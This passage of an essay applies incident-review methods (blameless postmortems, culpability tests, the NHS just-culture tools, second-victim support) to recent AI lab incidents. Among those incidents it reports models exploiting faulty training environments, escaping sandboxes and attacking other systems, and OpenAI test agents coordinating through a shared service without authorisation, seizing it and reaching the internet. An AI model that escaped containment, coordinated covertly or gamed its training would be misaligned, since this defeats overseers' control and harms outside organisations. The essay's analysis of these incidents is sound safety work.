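The first explanation affected the remedies. In July, Anthropic mainly planned better monitoring, better investigation tools and stricter checks on contractors, although it also promised more training to address Mythos 5's behaviour. By September it had added tests for reckless behaviour to its pre-release checks, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules. In one such exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic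 was unsure how far these results apply outside a simulation, but they suggest that closing the internet connection would have left a serious problem unsolved.

Waiting until September to disclose anything would have been worse, because the affected organisations needed to know and other labs needed to check their own tests. Anthropic did say in July that its findings reflected its current understanding. A lab could avoid a similar retraction by publishing the facts and urgent fixes first and withholding its judgement of the model until it has run experiments. Google recommends prompt postmortems partly because people's memories are fresh, which is a good reason to interview staff in the first week. Logs and stored models do not change, so examining them can take longer.

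### Whether blameless reviews spare managers

Critics often object that blameless reviews protect executives as well as engineers. Cherny blamed "the process, the culture, or the infra" rather than individuals, but managers have a lot of influence over all three.

Anthropic's August post shows the problem. The company explained that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments (simulated tasks on which models practise) faster than its systems could vet them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in training too long. Anthropic named none of the reviewers and said it was tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. This treats the reviewers fairly, but Anthropic did not say who had set the pace or whether anyone had objected to it. Its managers did respond by freezing changes to the environments for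 about a month in April.

Defenders of blameless review reply that firing someone is what protects managers. Lean Blog argues that a dismissal gives everyone a tidy story, whereas investigating the system raises awkward questions about why a step was manual or the company was shipping faster than its quality controls could handle. This is a good reply when the aim is to find causes. But Google tells reviewers not to indict "any individual or team", which includes executives, so reviewers can record that a deadline left no time for monitoring but not that someone was wrong to set it.

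Google's workbook describes an imagined meeting in which a vice president insists that someone must have known a plan was a bad idea and demands to know why nobody listened to that person. An engineer suggests asking instead whether there were warning signs and why "we" might have dismissed them. The gentler wording will probably get a fuller answer from an engineer who misread an ambiguous alert. It is less suitable for the emails in which two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring. A blameless review could include the emails and the executives' replies in its timeline, but it could not decide whether the executives should face consequences.

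### Fixes that nobody finishes

Another objection is that if nobody is at fault, nobody may feel obliged to make the repair. Google addresses this by giving every fix a named owner without naming a culprit for the incident. Naming an owner also matters for rules such as Anthropic's new ones for outside testers, which require a check before every evaluation that the test environment is properly sealed. Anthropic has not said publicly who on its own staff must confirm that the contractor has done the check.

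Research on software organisations suggests that recording a fix is much easier than finishing it. Pope and Sillito (2026), in *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution*, followed up 477 incidents between 2015 and 2024 at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. About 30% of the 1,362 proposed actions had no link to a tracked task, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether anyone carried them out. Of the 810 tracked tasks that the researchers could examine, staff had completed 73% and abandoned 11%, and the rest were still open. The typical closed task took 68 days, compared with 29 for other work, and a quarter of closed tasks took more than 447 days. Giving a task a higher priority was not associated with finishing it sooner.

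These results compare well with those for other tasks, of which staff completed only 62% in a comparison sample. The researchers thought that people might choose post-incident tasks more carefully. Still, more than a year is a long time to leave a weakness unfixed when it has already caused one incident. OpenAI's agents regained internet access within about a day of the tests restarting in July.

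Smaller studies describe how fixes get lost. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024) examined 13 published incident reports and found that 21 of their 50 lessons had no planned action. It also describes a team at a large technology company that, frustrated by repeated configuration errors, designed a tool to prevent them. Five years later, nobody had started building it. *Learning From Software Failures* (Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with ten engineers at a national space research centre and five at other organisations where failures can be catastrophic. All ten at the space centre had seen the same kinds of problem recur. An engineer in the car industry said that actions went into a wiki or an email, but he did not know "if anybody follows up".

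These studies show that a lab cannot assume its postmortem has fixed anything until someone checks. None of them compared blameless reviews with punitive ones, so they are not evidence that removing blame makes people less likely to finish repairs.

### Blame-aware reviews

J. Paul Reed, a consultant who helps companies run incident reviews, argued in TechBeacon that there is no such thing as a blameless postmortem. In his view, people are naturally inclined to blame because it relieves discomfort, and telling them not to only leads them to hide it. He preferred "blame-aware" reviews, in which participants acknowledge the urge, express it constructively and then move on to discussing what happened. PagerDuty, which sells incident-management software, has taken up his argument in its guide *The Blameless Postmortem*.

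Reed's evidence, mainly a TED talk and an appeal to evolution, was thin. But the experiments on outcome bias support his general point that good intentions are not enough. Allspaw had accepted that hindsight bias would continue to affect Etsy's reviews, so Reed disagreed more with the word "blameless" than with Allspaw's method.

Reed advised holding the review within 48 hours and using the same format every time, so that participants can pay attention to how they are treating each other. He also warned about self-blame, which may sound admirably responsible. If everyone accepts an engineer's "I should have been watching" as the explanation, they stop asking why one person had to watch.

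At one of Reed's clients, reviews remained hostile despite efforts to improve them because a senior vice president was holding a separate weekly meeting where managers had to explain outages and "take responsibility". The managers used the team reviews to collect material against one another. An AI lab could easily make the same mistake by running careful blameless reviews but letting executives use them when deciding pay, promotion or dismissal.

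### Evidence from software companies

There is little evidence that blameless reviews make software safer. Google says "with confidence" that its investment in postmortems has led to fewer outages, but gives no figures and no comparison with teams that work differently. Pope and Sillito measured whether people finished the repairs, not whether later incidents became rarer. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues concluded from earlier research that the long-term benefit of applying lessons from failures remains uncertain.

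The closest research concerns psychological safety, the shared belief that team members can admit mistakes and raise concerns without suffering for it. *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues, 2026) mapped 112 studies and found that psychological safety is generally associated with better software and higher productivity. An earlier review, *Psychological safety in software workplaces* (2025), includes research suggesting that openly discussing mistakes is one reason for the better software. But success may also make teams more relaxed about mistakes, and a team can be psychologically safe without holding formal postmortems. Manzoor and colleagues found only limited evidence that efforts to increase psychological safety work or that any gains last.

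No published study appears to compare later failures at software companies that review incidents without blame with failures at companies that punish people for them. Such a study would be difficult because staff who do not fear punishment may report more incidents, making a safer company look more dangerous. Researchers would need to count something that staff cannot hide, such as outages that customers notice.

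## Sorting acts with a culpability test

A blameless review gives managers no way to deal with someone who knowingly takes a dangerous shortcut, or who takes it again after a warning. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, a chapter of his book on organisational accidents, Reason (1997) called a "no-blame" culture "neither feasible nor desirable" because a small proportion of unsafe acts, such as sabotage, substance abuse and reckless rule-breaking, deserve punishment. He thought staff would find a blanket amnesty for such acts unfair and not credible.

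A culpability test is a fixed series of questions that managers work through after an incident to decide whether to console, coach or discipline the person involved. It is meant to set the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour in advance. Hospitals and airlines use several versions, which have mostly the same questions in different orders, and the order can change the verdict.

### Reason's decision tree

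Most versions descend from a decision tree that Reason published in 1997. Aviation bodies still circulate it, in copies such as Vietnam Airlines' *Just Culture decision tree for determining the culpability of unsafe acts* and adaptations such as Traficom's *Decision making chart*, from the Finnish transport agency. A manager using the tree works through five stages:

1. Did the person intend the action and its consequences? Someone who meant to cause harm has committed sabotage, and the questions stop there.
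2. Had the person taken an unauthorised substance? If so, a medical reason for taking it counts as mitigation.
3. Did the person knowingly break a safe operating procedure? If the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct, breaking it was a "possible reckless violation". If it was not, the organisation induced the violation.
4. Would a comparable colleague have done the same? If not, the manager looks for gaps in training, selection or experience. An error that follows from such gaps is "system-induced", and an error without them is possibly negligent.
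5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? The error is blameless either way, but someone with a history may need training or counselling.

The question about a comparable colleague is the substitution test, which Neil Johnston, a human factors specialist and training captain at the airline Aer Lingus, proposed in 1995. The reviewer imagines replacing the person with someone from the same line of work who has similar qualifications and experience, and considers how events looked to the people involved at the time. Johnston thought that if the replacement would probably have acted the same way, blame would only obscure the weaknesses in the system.

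Suppose an engineer gives a model a live password because the live and dummy passwords are in the same file under similar names. Most of her colleagues would eventually make the same mistake, so she passes the test. Warning her would not fix the file.

A reviewer can also ask real colleagues whether they could be sure of not making the same mistake. This makes the test easier to pass, because an engineer may be unsure about herself even if nine out of ten engineers would have chosen correctly.

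### Console, coach or punish

David Marx, a consultant on human error, devised a simpler scheme based on what the person understood about the risk:

- Human error is a slip or mistake that the person did not intend. The manager consoles them.
- At-risk behaviour is a shortcut whose danger the person does not see or wrongly thinks justified. The manager coaches them.
- Reckless behaviour is a decision to take a serious risk that the person knows to be unjustified. The manager punishes them.

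Many hospitals have combined Marx's categories with Reason's questions. In the University of Maryland Medical System's flow chart (UMMS, 2020), managers must also look for system failures in all three of Marx's categories, including recklessness. If they cannot answer a question, they should pause and talk to the people who were there. Another hospital chart, the *Just Culture Guide* (2017), identifies at-risk behaviour by asking whether the employee had a "good faith, but mistaken belief" that the risk was small or justifiable. It also warns that repeated human errors may amount to at-risk behaviour.

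The at-risk behaviour category is the most useful part of the scheme for a lab. It covers engineers who deliberately skip a connection check because the template has always worked, without knowingly endangering anyone. In the Aerospace Corporation slides *Just Culture and the Psychology of Failure*, Braun (2026) reminds managers that such shortcuts often serve the organisation's goals rather than the employee's own. A manager who praises a team for finishing early may be rewarding a shortcut.

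However, the scheme depends on what a person believed, and an employee who expects punishment for recklessness has reason to claim ignorance. Written records help, because a message such as "this is risky but we need it by Friday" would show that the engineer who wrote it saw the danger, although she might still have thought the risk justified.

### The British hospital versions

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) took up culpability tests because hospitals were suspending staff too readily. The National Audit Office found that the NHS had excluded more than 1,000 full-time clinical staff from work between April 2001 and July 2002, at an estimated cost of £29 million, according to Personnel Today. The NHS excluded some of them despite evidence that the system, rather than the individual, had failed.

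The National Patient Safety Agency, an NHS body, based a decision tree on Reason's to help managers decide whether suspending a staff member was essential. *The Incident Decision Tree* (Meadows, Baker and Butler, 2005) reported that managers commonly suspended whoever was involved in an incident because they believed this protected patients. The tree took managers through four tests: deliberate harm, incapacity (illness or substance abuse), foresight (whether the person had departed from agreed procedures) and substitution. One hospital trust that adopted the tree in 2004 added its own safeguards. Its *Guidelines for the Conduct of Formal Investigations*, later published by the Thirlwall Inquiry, required managers to involve a human resources adviser from the start and tell employees of their right to consult a staff representative.

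The NHS has since replaced the tree twice, with NHS England's *A just culture guide* in 2018 and its *Being fair tool* on 9 May 2025. AHCS's *NHS England launch “Being Fair” tool for fair responses to safety incidents*, a notice from a body that registers healthcare scientists, confirms the second replacement. Older versions remain in circulation, and NHS Wales' *A guide to a just culture* builds on the 2018 text.

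| | 2018 guide | 2025 tool |
|---|---|---|
| Order of questions | Deliberate harm, health, foresight, substitution, mitigating circumstances | Substitution, foresight, deliberate harm, health, mitigating circumstances |
| When managers may use it | At any point, once an investigation suggests a concern about an individual | Only after a systems-based review has started and raised such a concern |
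| Who uses it | Managers | Someone from the patient safety team and someone from the workforce team, together |
| Foresight questions | Did a procedure apply? Was it workable and in routine use? Did the person knowingly depart from it? | Did a procedure apply? Was it workable, and did it reflect accepted practice? |
| If peers would have done the same | Action against the individual is unlikely to be appropriate | The systems-based review continues, unless there is still concern about recklessness, wilful neglect or malice |

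A manager using the 2025 tool first considers whether any nurse would have acted the same way in that job, whereas the 2018 guide started with whether the nurse had meant to hurt someone. The manager must have learned something about the job by then, because the systems-based review comes before the assessment.

The NHS already applies similar ideas to computing. NHS England's *Supporting organisations to manage data incident response in a just culture*, written for staff who handle data protection and cyber security, reserves personal accountability for gross negligence and deliberate acts. The 2025 tool should therefore be a reasonable choice for three cases from AI labs, with "peers" meaning people who do the same job at the same company.

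### Irregular and the missed domain

Irregular's engineers did not notice that the company name they had invented for a hacking exercise matched a little-known real domain.

Whether a comparable engineer would have missed the domain depends on how such names were usually checked, which Irregular has not described. A web search can easily miss an obscure site, but a search of the registration records will find the domain if the engineer tries the right ending. If a web search was the normal practice, most colleagues would have made the same mistake, and the manager should return to the systems-based review. If the team skipped a records lookup that colleagues always did, the manager would go on to the questions about training, supervision and procedures, and could recommend more supervision or even discipline.

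The public facts favour the more lenient verdict. Irregular wrote that its initial review did not find the overlap, which implies that someone carried out a review. It now plans to recheck names before each run because people register new domains all the time, so the old process probably relied on a single check when engineers designed the exercise. In Marx's terms this looks like human error, so the manager should console the engineers and improve the check.

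That verdict covers only the choice of name, because the 2018 guide requires managers to assess one action at a time. Whoever left the internet connection open would need a separate assessment, as would anyone whose job was to test it. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic has published enough information to begin those assessments.

### Anthropic and the dismissed flags

Anthropic uses software to flag training environments that look faulty, for example because a model could earn a high score by cheating. A person then reviews each flag, and reviewers have sometimes dismissed correct ones as false alarms.

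Such mistakes can have serious effects. In an experiment published in August, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating had occurred or was possible. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The reviewers presumably knew that a faulty environment was undesirable, since Anthropic had worried about cheating for years. But each of them was looking at one flag among many and did not have these results, which make it easy to judge the reviewers harshly in hindsight.

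The reviewers would probably pass the substitution test. Anthropic mentioned "reviewers" in the plural, and if several people made the same mistake under the same conditions, a colleague would probably have made it too. The conditions were difficult because Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Anthropic also expects to increase the share of its software's flags that are correct, so the reviewers had presumably seen many false alarms.

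The foresight questions lead to the same conclusion. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which suggests the old criteria were too loose. A reviewer who followed them was doing what the company asked. A reviewer who dismissed flags without opening them, thinking they were nearly always wrong, would need coaching. A reviewer who knew a flag was right and dismissed it to keep training on schedule would be reckless, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests anyone did this.

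Anthropic has not said when the dismissals happened, and the timing could change the assessment. If they happened before its month-long freeze on changes in April, the workload would be a strong mitigating circumstance. During the freeze, Anthropic rebuilt its review process and found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. A reviewer who dismissed a correct flag after that would have had a better process to work with and more reason to take flags seriously.

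Anthropic could also run the substitution test as an experiment. It could give the same flags to other reviewers under the usual time pressure, mixed with actual false alarms in the usual proportion, without revealing which were which. If these reviewers also dismissed the correct flags, the original reviewers would pass the test based on evidence instead of a manager's guess. If one person had dismissed far more correct flags than colleagues with similar workloads, the manager would have a reason to look at that person's training.

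### OpenAI and the advice of June 27

On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a hacking test did not need to stop, although they had found its agents passing messages through a shared service and using it to reach other parts of the network.

Nothing published suggests that the staff meant harm or were unwell. The verdict therefore depends mainly on what their peers would have done and which procedures applied, and OpenAI has not published either. Different facts would lead to very different results:

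| What OpenAI's records might show | What a manager would conclude | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff on other shifts had given the same advice about similar alerts | Peers would have done the same | No action against the staff; review the advice that responders give |
| Colleagues had received training on agents that escape tests, and these staff had missed it | They lacked training that their peers had | A discussion with their supervisor |
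| No procedure covered agents that communicate with one another or cross boundaries | No agreed protocol applied | No action against the staff; write a procedure |
| A procedure required them to stop the test, but teams usually ignored it | The protocol did not reflect accepted practice | No action against the staff; find out why teams ignored it |
| A procedure required them to stop the test, and trained colleagues followed it | They departed from a workable protocol | Anything from more supervision to discipline, unless there were mitigating circumstances |
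| They recognised a serious danger to outsiders and disregarded it | They may have been reckless | A formal process |

A missing procedure fits the public record best. OpenAI wrote in August that agents' behaviour does not always fit traditional categories of safety or security incident. It was still developing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. That suggests responders had no clear trigger for escalation in June. But OpenAI also referred to an existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and has not published what the plan required of on-call staff.

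OpenAI has since introduced a stricter rule under which its safety, security and research teams are expected to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false. The June responders had established that their alert was real, so under this rule they should have stopped the test. It would be unfair to judge them by a rule that did not exist yet, but the rule gives managers a much clearer standard for the next case.

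Another team saw the message board in late May, which complicates the substitution test. The activity continued afterwards, though it is unclear whether anyone decided to allow it. If the team did judge that nothing needed to stop, the June responders could point out that others at OpenAI had made the same decision a month earlier.

The same fact could also mean that staff across OpenAI had grown used to agents misusing the service, a process known as normalisation of deviance. In that case, every comparable colleague might have let the test continue, and everyone would pass the substitution test. The substitution test compares a person with a group, so it cannot detect a fault that the whole group shares. The foresight questions have the same weakness, since a procedure that everyone ignores does not reflect accepted practice. The question about training identifies only someone who missed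 a course that colleagues attended, so it would not reveal that OpenAI had trained nobody.

Supporters of these tests can reply that the tests decide only what happens to the individual. NMC's *Promote a culture of openness and learning*, guidance from Britain's nursing regulator, tells employers that if someone with similar experience would have acted the same way, there are likely to be wider problems to address. Clearing the individual should therefore lead to a closer look at how the practice spread. But under the NHS tool the case then returns to a systems-based review, and if that review is blameless, the managers who let the practice spread will also escape blame.

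The May team may not be a good comparison, because it was watching a training run and responding to security alerts may not have been its job. Responders on July 19 stopped the same test after tracing an alert to it, but by then OpenAI had discovered that agents had taken control of the shared service on June 26. Nothing published indicates that the June staff knew this. If someone else made the final decision on June 27, that person would need a separate assessment.

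With only the public facts, a manager could not get past the opening questions of the NHS tool. If the answers about training or supervision are unknown, the manager has to speak to the person's supervisor and continue the systems-based review. SwissPSA, in its adaptation of Reason's tree, presumes innocence and resolves uncertain answers in the individual's favour. This is the right default for discipline, but it should not be an excuse for leaving the facts unknown. OpenAI could complete most of the table from its on-call instructions, training records and internal messages. Outsiders would need permission to talk to the staff. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to have that permission.

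### Whether assessors would agree

Culpability tests are supposed to produce consistent decisions. Meadows and colleagues reported initial findings that the Incident Decision Tree was robust and adaptable across professions and types of healthcare. These findings are useful when considering the test for a new workplace, but they do not establish that two managers with the same file would reach the same verdict.

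The choice of culpability test alone can change the result. Suppose a lab requires engineers to confirm that a test environment is offline before every run. The check is quick and the instructions are clear, but most engineers skip it because the template has never failed. Then one engineer skips it on a day when the template is wrong.

- Under Reason's tree, she knowingly broke a workable procedure, which is a possible reckless violation. The manager never gets as far as comparing her with her colleagues.
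- Under Marx's scheme, she took a shortcut without seeing the danger, so she needs coaching.
- Under the 2018 NHS guide, the check was not in routine use, so singling her out is unlikely to be appropriate.
- Under the 2025 NHS tool, her colleagues would have done the same, so the manager returns to the systems-based review at the opening question.

She could face anything from discipline to no action on the same facts, depending on which version of the test the lab uses. A lab should therefore choose its version before an incident, so that managers can't pick the one that gives the verdict they want.

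Even within one test, managers have to interpret words such as "workable" and "significant". SHP, a magazine for safety professionals, describes a large energy company that replaced its flow chart with a list of questions, including whether a supervisor had told or influenced the person to act as they did. A list works better for complicated cases because managers can consider every question, whatever they answered to the others. But it probably makes verdicts less predictable, since managers must decide how much weight to give each answer.

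The severity of the harm can also influence assessors. Neither NHS version includes a question about how badly the patient was hurt, but assessors usually know. Experiments on outcome bias suggest that this knowledge could distort a substitution test in particular, because a bad result made Aiyer, Kam and colleagues' participants less inclined to think that most others would have made the same choice. Caplan, Posner and Cheney's anaesthesiologists also showed outcome bias, despite their professional experience. Participants in both experiments gave their opinions without a flow chart, so the results measure the bias but not how well a culpability test overcomes it.

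Severity also affects who faces a test at all. An engineer who skips a check without causing harm will probably never be assessed, while a colleague who causes harm by skipping the same check will be. The 2025 tool makes harm an explicit factor in the most serious cases, where hospitals must refer to the police any suspected crime that contributed to death or life-changing injury.

A lab could reduce these problems with little effort. It could have two assessors work separately and compare their answers before discussing them. It could also give them a file that ends at the moment of decision. For June 27, the file would contain the alert, the instructions and the responders' notes, but nothing about Hugging Face. Everyone at OpenAI knows what happened next, so the assessors would have to come from elsewhere and read a disguised version.

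### Who draws the line

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and one of the best-known critics of culpability tests, argues in *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures* that disputes over where to draw the line on culpability distract from the question of who gets to draw it. In his view, somebody has to decide that a risk was unreasonable or a mistake negligent, because even a careful investigator cannot discover culpability in the act itself. A manager, a prosecutor and a fellow engineer may decide differently, and the person with the most power usually prevails. Dekker accepts that people's wish for a clear line makes intuitive sense, since without one anything seems to be allowed, which is bad for morale and for management's credibility.

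One of Reason's own examples supports Dekker. Reason praised a British Airways policy under which the airline would not consider disciplining staff who reported an incident unless they had taken risks that "no reasonably prudent employee" with their training and experience would have taken. This is a generous version of the substitution test. But under the policy, that judgement is made "in the Company's opinion", so the airline decides what a prudent employee would do, even when its own schedules or training are part of the problem.

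Defenders of the tests reply that staff can help to draw the line. In a foreword to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from the international aviation safety network GAIN, Reason wrote that an organisation must first negotiate where the line falls, and that a grey area will always need case-by-case decisions. He added that aviation organisations that had begun this process judged only around 10% of the actions behind bad events to be culpable. Staff have less to fear from reporting if they know that about nine in ten such actions will go unpunished.

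The 10% figure suggests that managers using these tests are not punishing people freely. It doesn't establish that they are punishing the right people, because the organisations that decided which acts were culpable also produced the figure. Negotiation is a better answer to Dekker, provided that staff have real influence over the result. The NHS has moved somewhat closer to his position by requiring two teams to apply the 2025 tool together. It also tells the teams to consider beforehand who was hurt, what those people need and who should provide it, which are Dekker's questions from restorative practice.

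Neither safeguard removes the employer's control. If OpenAI alone assessed the advice of June 27, it would be judging whether its staff or its own instructions had failed. Blaming the staff would be convenient for executives, since a finding against the instructions could be embarrassing or legally costly. A lab that wants staff to trust the verdict could give them a say in choosing the test and appoint at least one assessor who does not report to the executives concerned.

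### Finding a comparable colleague

The substitution test works best in occupations with many trained people and established practices. A hospital can compare a ward nurse with thousands of others. An AI lab may have only a handful of people who respond to alerts from agents, all trained by the same managers. The work itself may be only a few months old.

The choice of peer group can then decide the outcome. OpenAI acknowledges that recognising agent misbehaviour can require expertise from several teams, including security and alignment. A security engineer who saw the June alert might have noticed scanning inside a research network and been reassured to learn that it came from a hacking test. An alignment researcher might have worried much more about agents cooperating without permission. If the on-call staff came from security, it would be unfair to compare them with alignment researchers,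 but it would still be worth asking why nobody with alignment expertise was on call.

A lab could look for peers at other companies. Responders from several labs could read the same disguised file and write down what they would do before learning the outcome. This would help detect a bad habit confined to one company, though not one shared by the whole industry. Labs would have to reveal some security details to competitors, so a neutral organisation might need to prepare the files.

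Some of the work also has precedents. Agents that leave messages for one another are a recent problem, but security teams have dealt for decades with intruders who use one machine to reach others. The responders found both kinds of activity on June 27. A reviewer could reasonably excuse them for not understanding the messages but still expect them to take the movement through the network seriously, because established security practice covers it. Judging each part of the decision separately leaves fewer questions without any standard.

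Where no standard exists, almost every honest mistake will pass both the substitution and the foresight tests, leaving only recklessness and deliberate harm to punish. That is fair to the first people who face a new problem, but it becomes less fair to everyone else as knowledge spreads. Since August, Anthropic has asked outside testers of its pre-release models to confirm before every cybersecurity evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to monitor runs in real time. An engineer who skips those steps now cannot claim that nobody knew they were needed. A lab should also record when it first learned of each new kind of failure and which staff it told, because a responder who never heard about the May sighting should not be judged as if they had.

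## Repairing harm, including harm to staff

A culpability test ends with a decision about the person who made the mistake, which does not restore a hacked company's data and may not help an engineer who can no longer sleep. Supporters of a restorative approach start instead with the people an incident has hurt, and they count staff among them. Bereaved families do not oppose helping staff, but some object strongly to calling staff victims.

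### The second victim

The term "second victim" comes from *Medical error* (Wu, 2000), a short article in the *British Medical Journal*. When Albert Wu was a junior doctor, a colleague missed the signs of a heart emergency on a patient's electrocardiogram. Word spread quickly, and the other doctors judged the colleague incompetent. Wu privately wondered whether he would have made the same mistake. He called patients the first victims of medical errors and the doctors who make the errors the second victims. He wrote that doctors who get no support may become angry and blame the patient or other staff, and that some burn out or turn to alcohol.

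Wu advised colleagues to let the doctor describe what happened, ask how the doctor was coping and talk about mistakes they had made themselves, without playing down the error. The doctor also had a duty to tell the patient. Discussion of what to change should come only after that. A blameless postmortem usually begins with the timeline, so following Wu's advice would mean having the supportive conversation first.

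Scott, Hirschinger and colleagues (2009), in *The natural history of recovery for the healthcare provider “second victim”*, interviewed 31 staff at the University of Missouri's health system who had been through such an event. They identified six stages, the first three of which can overlap:

1. Chaos and accident response: the person realises that something has gone wrong and gets help, but has trouble concentrating on the patient.
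2. Intrusive reflections: they replay the event, wonder what they missed and often withdraw from other people.
3. Restoring personal integrity: they look for someone to confide in and worry that colleagues will never trust them again.
4. Enduring the inquisition: they explain themselves to one investigator after another and fear for their job or licence.
5. Obtaining emotional first aid: they look for help, often without knowing whom they are allowed to talk to.
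6. Moving on: they leave or transfer ("dropping out"), carry on but remain troubled ("surviving"), or use the experience to improve their work ("thriving").

Gossip made the third stage worse. One interviewee wanted to confess at a staff meeting because colleagues were finding out a few at a time and the remarks never seemed to end. The fifth stage was lonelier because of privacy law, which left another interviewee feeling unable to tell even her husband what had happened.

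Scott and colleagues called this course "largely predictable", a strong conclusion to draw from 31 volunteers at one employer. They found the interviewees through past investigations, so they probably missed many people who had already left. Their only check was to have a group of colleagues apply the stages to current cases for a month. The stages are a useful guide to what someone may be going through, but a manager should not expect everyone to follow them in order.

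### How common the distress is

In a 2007 survey at the same health system, 175 of 1,160 staff, or about one in seven, said that a patient safety event in the past year had caused them problems such as anxiety, depression or doubts about their ability to do the job. Of those, 68% said they had received no support from the institution.

Rates are much higher in studies of people who have been involved in an adverse event. Across 18 studies with 11,649 healthcare workers, the pooled rates were 81% for troubling memories, 76% for anxiety and 72% for remorse. The rate for anxiety could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 95%, so these figures show only that distress is common. *Second victim syndrome in surgeons* (Bryan, Ketley and colleagues, 2026), a newer meta-analysis of 36 papers, found anxiety in 56% of surgeons, guilt in 54% and disturbed sleep in 51%.

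Most of these studies are voluntary surveys, and people who were badly affected may be more likely to reply. Response rates in Bryan and colleagues' review ranged from 10% to 98%. For *Second Victim Phenomenon in an Austrian Hospital*, Krommer, Ablöscher and colleagues (2023) sent a questionnaire to 2,800 employees of a Vienna hospital. Of the 966 who replied, 43% said they had been a second victim at least once. If none of the others had been affected, the figure for all 2,800 would be about 15%. There is very little research of any kind on some groups. A 2023 review, *Second victim syndrome in intensive care unit healthcare workers*, included only five studies, three of them by the same team.

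Estimated rates of distress also depend heavily on how researchers measure it. Bryan and colleagues cite a survey of 292 Dutch orthopaedic surgeons that used a standard clinical questionnaire and found rates of 8.3% for anxiety, compared with 6% in the general population, and 4.8% for depression, compared with 3%. Screening for post-traumatic stress in several groups of surgeons gave rates from 0.3% to 36%. Feeling anxious after harming a patient is normal, but far fewer people seem to develop a clinical disorder. Most people also recover fairly quickly. In a survey of 467 urologists, 74% said the emotional effects had lasted less than six months, although 13% still had symptoms after a year.

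### Effects on later work

Even an employer that cared only about safety would have reason to pay attention to staff distress, because it may change how people work, sometimes for the better. Busch, Moretti and colleagues (2020), in *Dealing with adverse events*, pooled studies of how second victims cope and found that 89% paid closer attention to detail and 77% made a concrete plan to solve the problem. But 74% criticised or lectured themselves, which is less clearly useful.

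Other changes protect the doctor more than the patient. Surgeons in Bryan and colleagues' review became more cautious about which cases they took and ordered more tests, and about 22% avoided certain procedures, situations or patients. One surgeon admitted that taking less risk was not always in the patient's best interests. Some also reported calling a colleague more readily, which could well make patients safer. An engineer at an AI lab might protect themselves in a similar way by stopping every test at the first odd log entry, or by quietly giving up running tests.

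About 20% of surgeons felt an urge to leave the profession, but this estimate comes from three studies and the true figure could be anywhere from 7% to 44%. Far fewer leave than want to. Several of Scott and colleagues' interviewees had only moved to another unit, and some found that the fresh start helped.

The evidence on further errors is weaker. In two small studies, 25 of 197 surgeons said their performance or decisions had suffered. Others thought lost sleep made another mistake more likely. This is plausible, but nobody in these studies checked the surgeons' later results. Distress could also be a result of poor performance, not just a cause.

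Its effect on reporting is uncertain for a similar reason. A person who dreads colleagues' opinions has a reason to keep quiet about the next near miss, and Wu described the instinct to see whether anyone had noticed a mistake. Bryan and colleagues also found doctors reluctant to write honest reflections on their errors, partly because of a well-known British court case. But fear of punishment and distress usually occur together, so these accounts don't show how much each one discourages reporting. If the threat of punishment stays the same, counselling might make staff feel better without making them report more.

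### Peer support in Missouri

Missouri's health system used its findings to set up a support team called forYOU. Scott and colleagues recommended training supervisors and colleagues to help in the first hours and days. Hospitals could refer people who needed more help to chaplains, social workers and other specialists already on staff. The aim was to reach staff quickly, because many interviewees had not known whom to call. One said the hospital had a policy for needle injuries but none for staff in their situation.

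Relying on colleagues fits how people behave. In Bryan and colleagues' review, 73% of surgeons had talked to a colleague after an adverse event, but only 11% had used formal counselling and 2% a regional or national support service. Surgeons said they distrusted counsellors they did not know, feared looking weak or had no time. An employer that only circulates a helpline number will therefore probably help few people.

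The support staff had before Missouri's forYOU programme is better documented than the programme's benefits. PSQH's *Second Victim Support* repeats that only about a third of affected staff had received institutional support in 2007. Bryan and colleagues found only preliminary results for peer support among surgeons. Participants liked it, and many thought it had improved safety and their departments' culture. These opinions are encouraging but do not establish that supported staff recover faster or make fewer mistakes. A stronger study would offer the programme to some departments a year before others and compare sickness, resignations and reports.

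### Dekker's three questions

Peer support can leave the rest of an organisation's response unchanged. A hospital could send a nurse a trained listener and still suspend her the next day. Sidney Dekker, the critic of culpability tests, wants to change that response. He calls the usual approach retributive, because managers ask which rule someone broke, how serious the breach was, and what the consequence should be. In a restorative just culture, they ask who is hurt, what those people need, and who is obliged to meet those needs.

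Consider again the imaginary model that reached a real company's server because of a mistyped setting. The answers might be:

- Who is hurt? The company, perhaps its customers, and the engineer who entered the setting.
- What do they need? The company needs to know exactly what the model did and may need help in checking its systems. The engineer may need a few days away from on-call work, and a part in designing the fix.
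- Whose obligation is it? The lab's security team owes the company an account, and the engineer owes the team an honest description. The engineer's manager must arrange the time off, while an executive may have to pay for repairs or move a deadline.

People remain accountable under this approach, but mostly for what they do next. Dekker treats an "account" as something a person tells so that others can learn from it, rather than a debt settled by punishment. Unlike a culpability test, the approach also gives managers duties even when nobody broke a rule. It works only if the people affected help the lab answer all three questions.

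### What Mersey Care changed

The best-known trial of these ideas was at Mersey Care, an NHS trust (a public body that runs health services) providing community and mental health care around Liverpool. It employed about 8,000 people and had an unusually high number of disciplinary cases in 2014. It first tried to improve and speed up its disciplinary process, with more training for human resources staff. By 2015 its leaders had concluded this was not working. Half of the clinical staff said they felt inhibited from speaking out about adverse events, and many saw suspension as a punishment, although the trust intended it as a neutral precaution.

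Kaur, de Boer and colleagues (2019), in *Restorative Just Culture*, describe what the trust did over the next 18 months:

- It replaced investigations of supposed offenders with conversations among everyone involved in an incident.
- It stopped suspending staff unless there was evidence of a threat.
- It gave other staff the facts sooner, to stop rumours.
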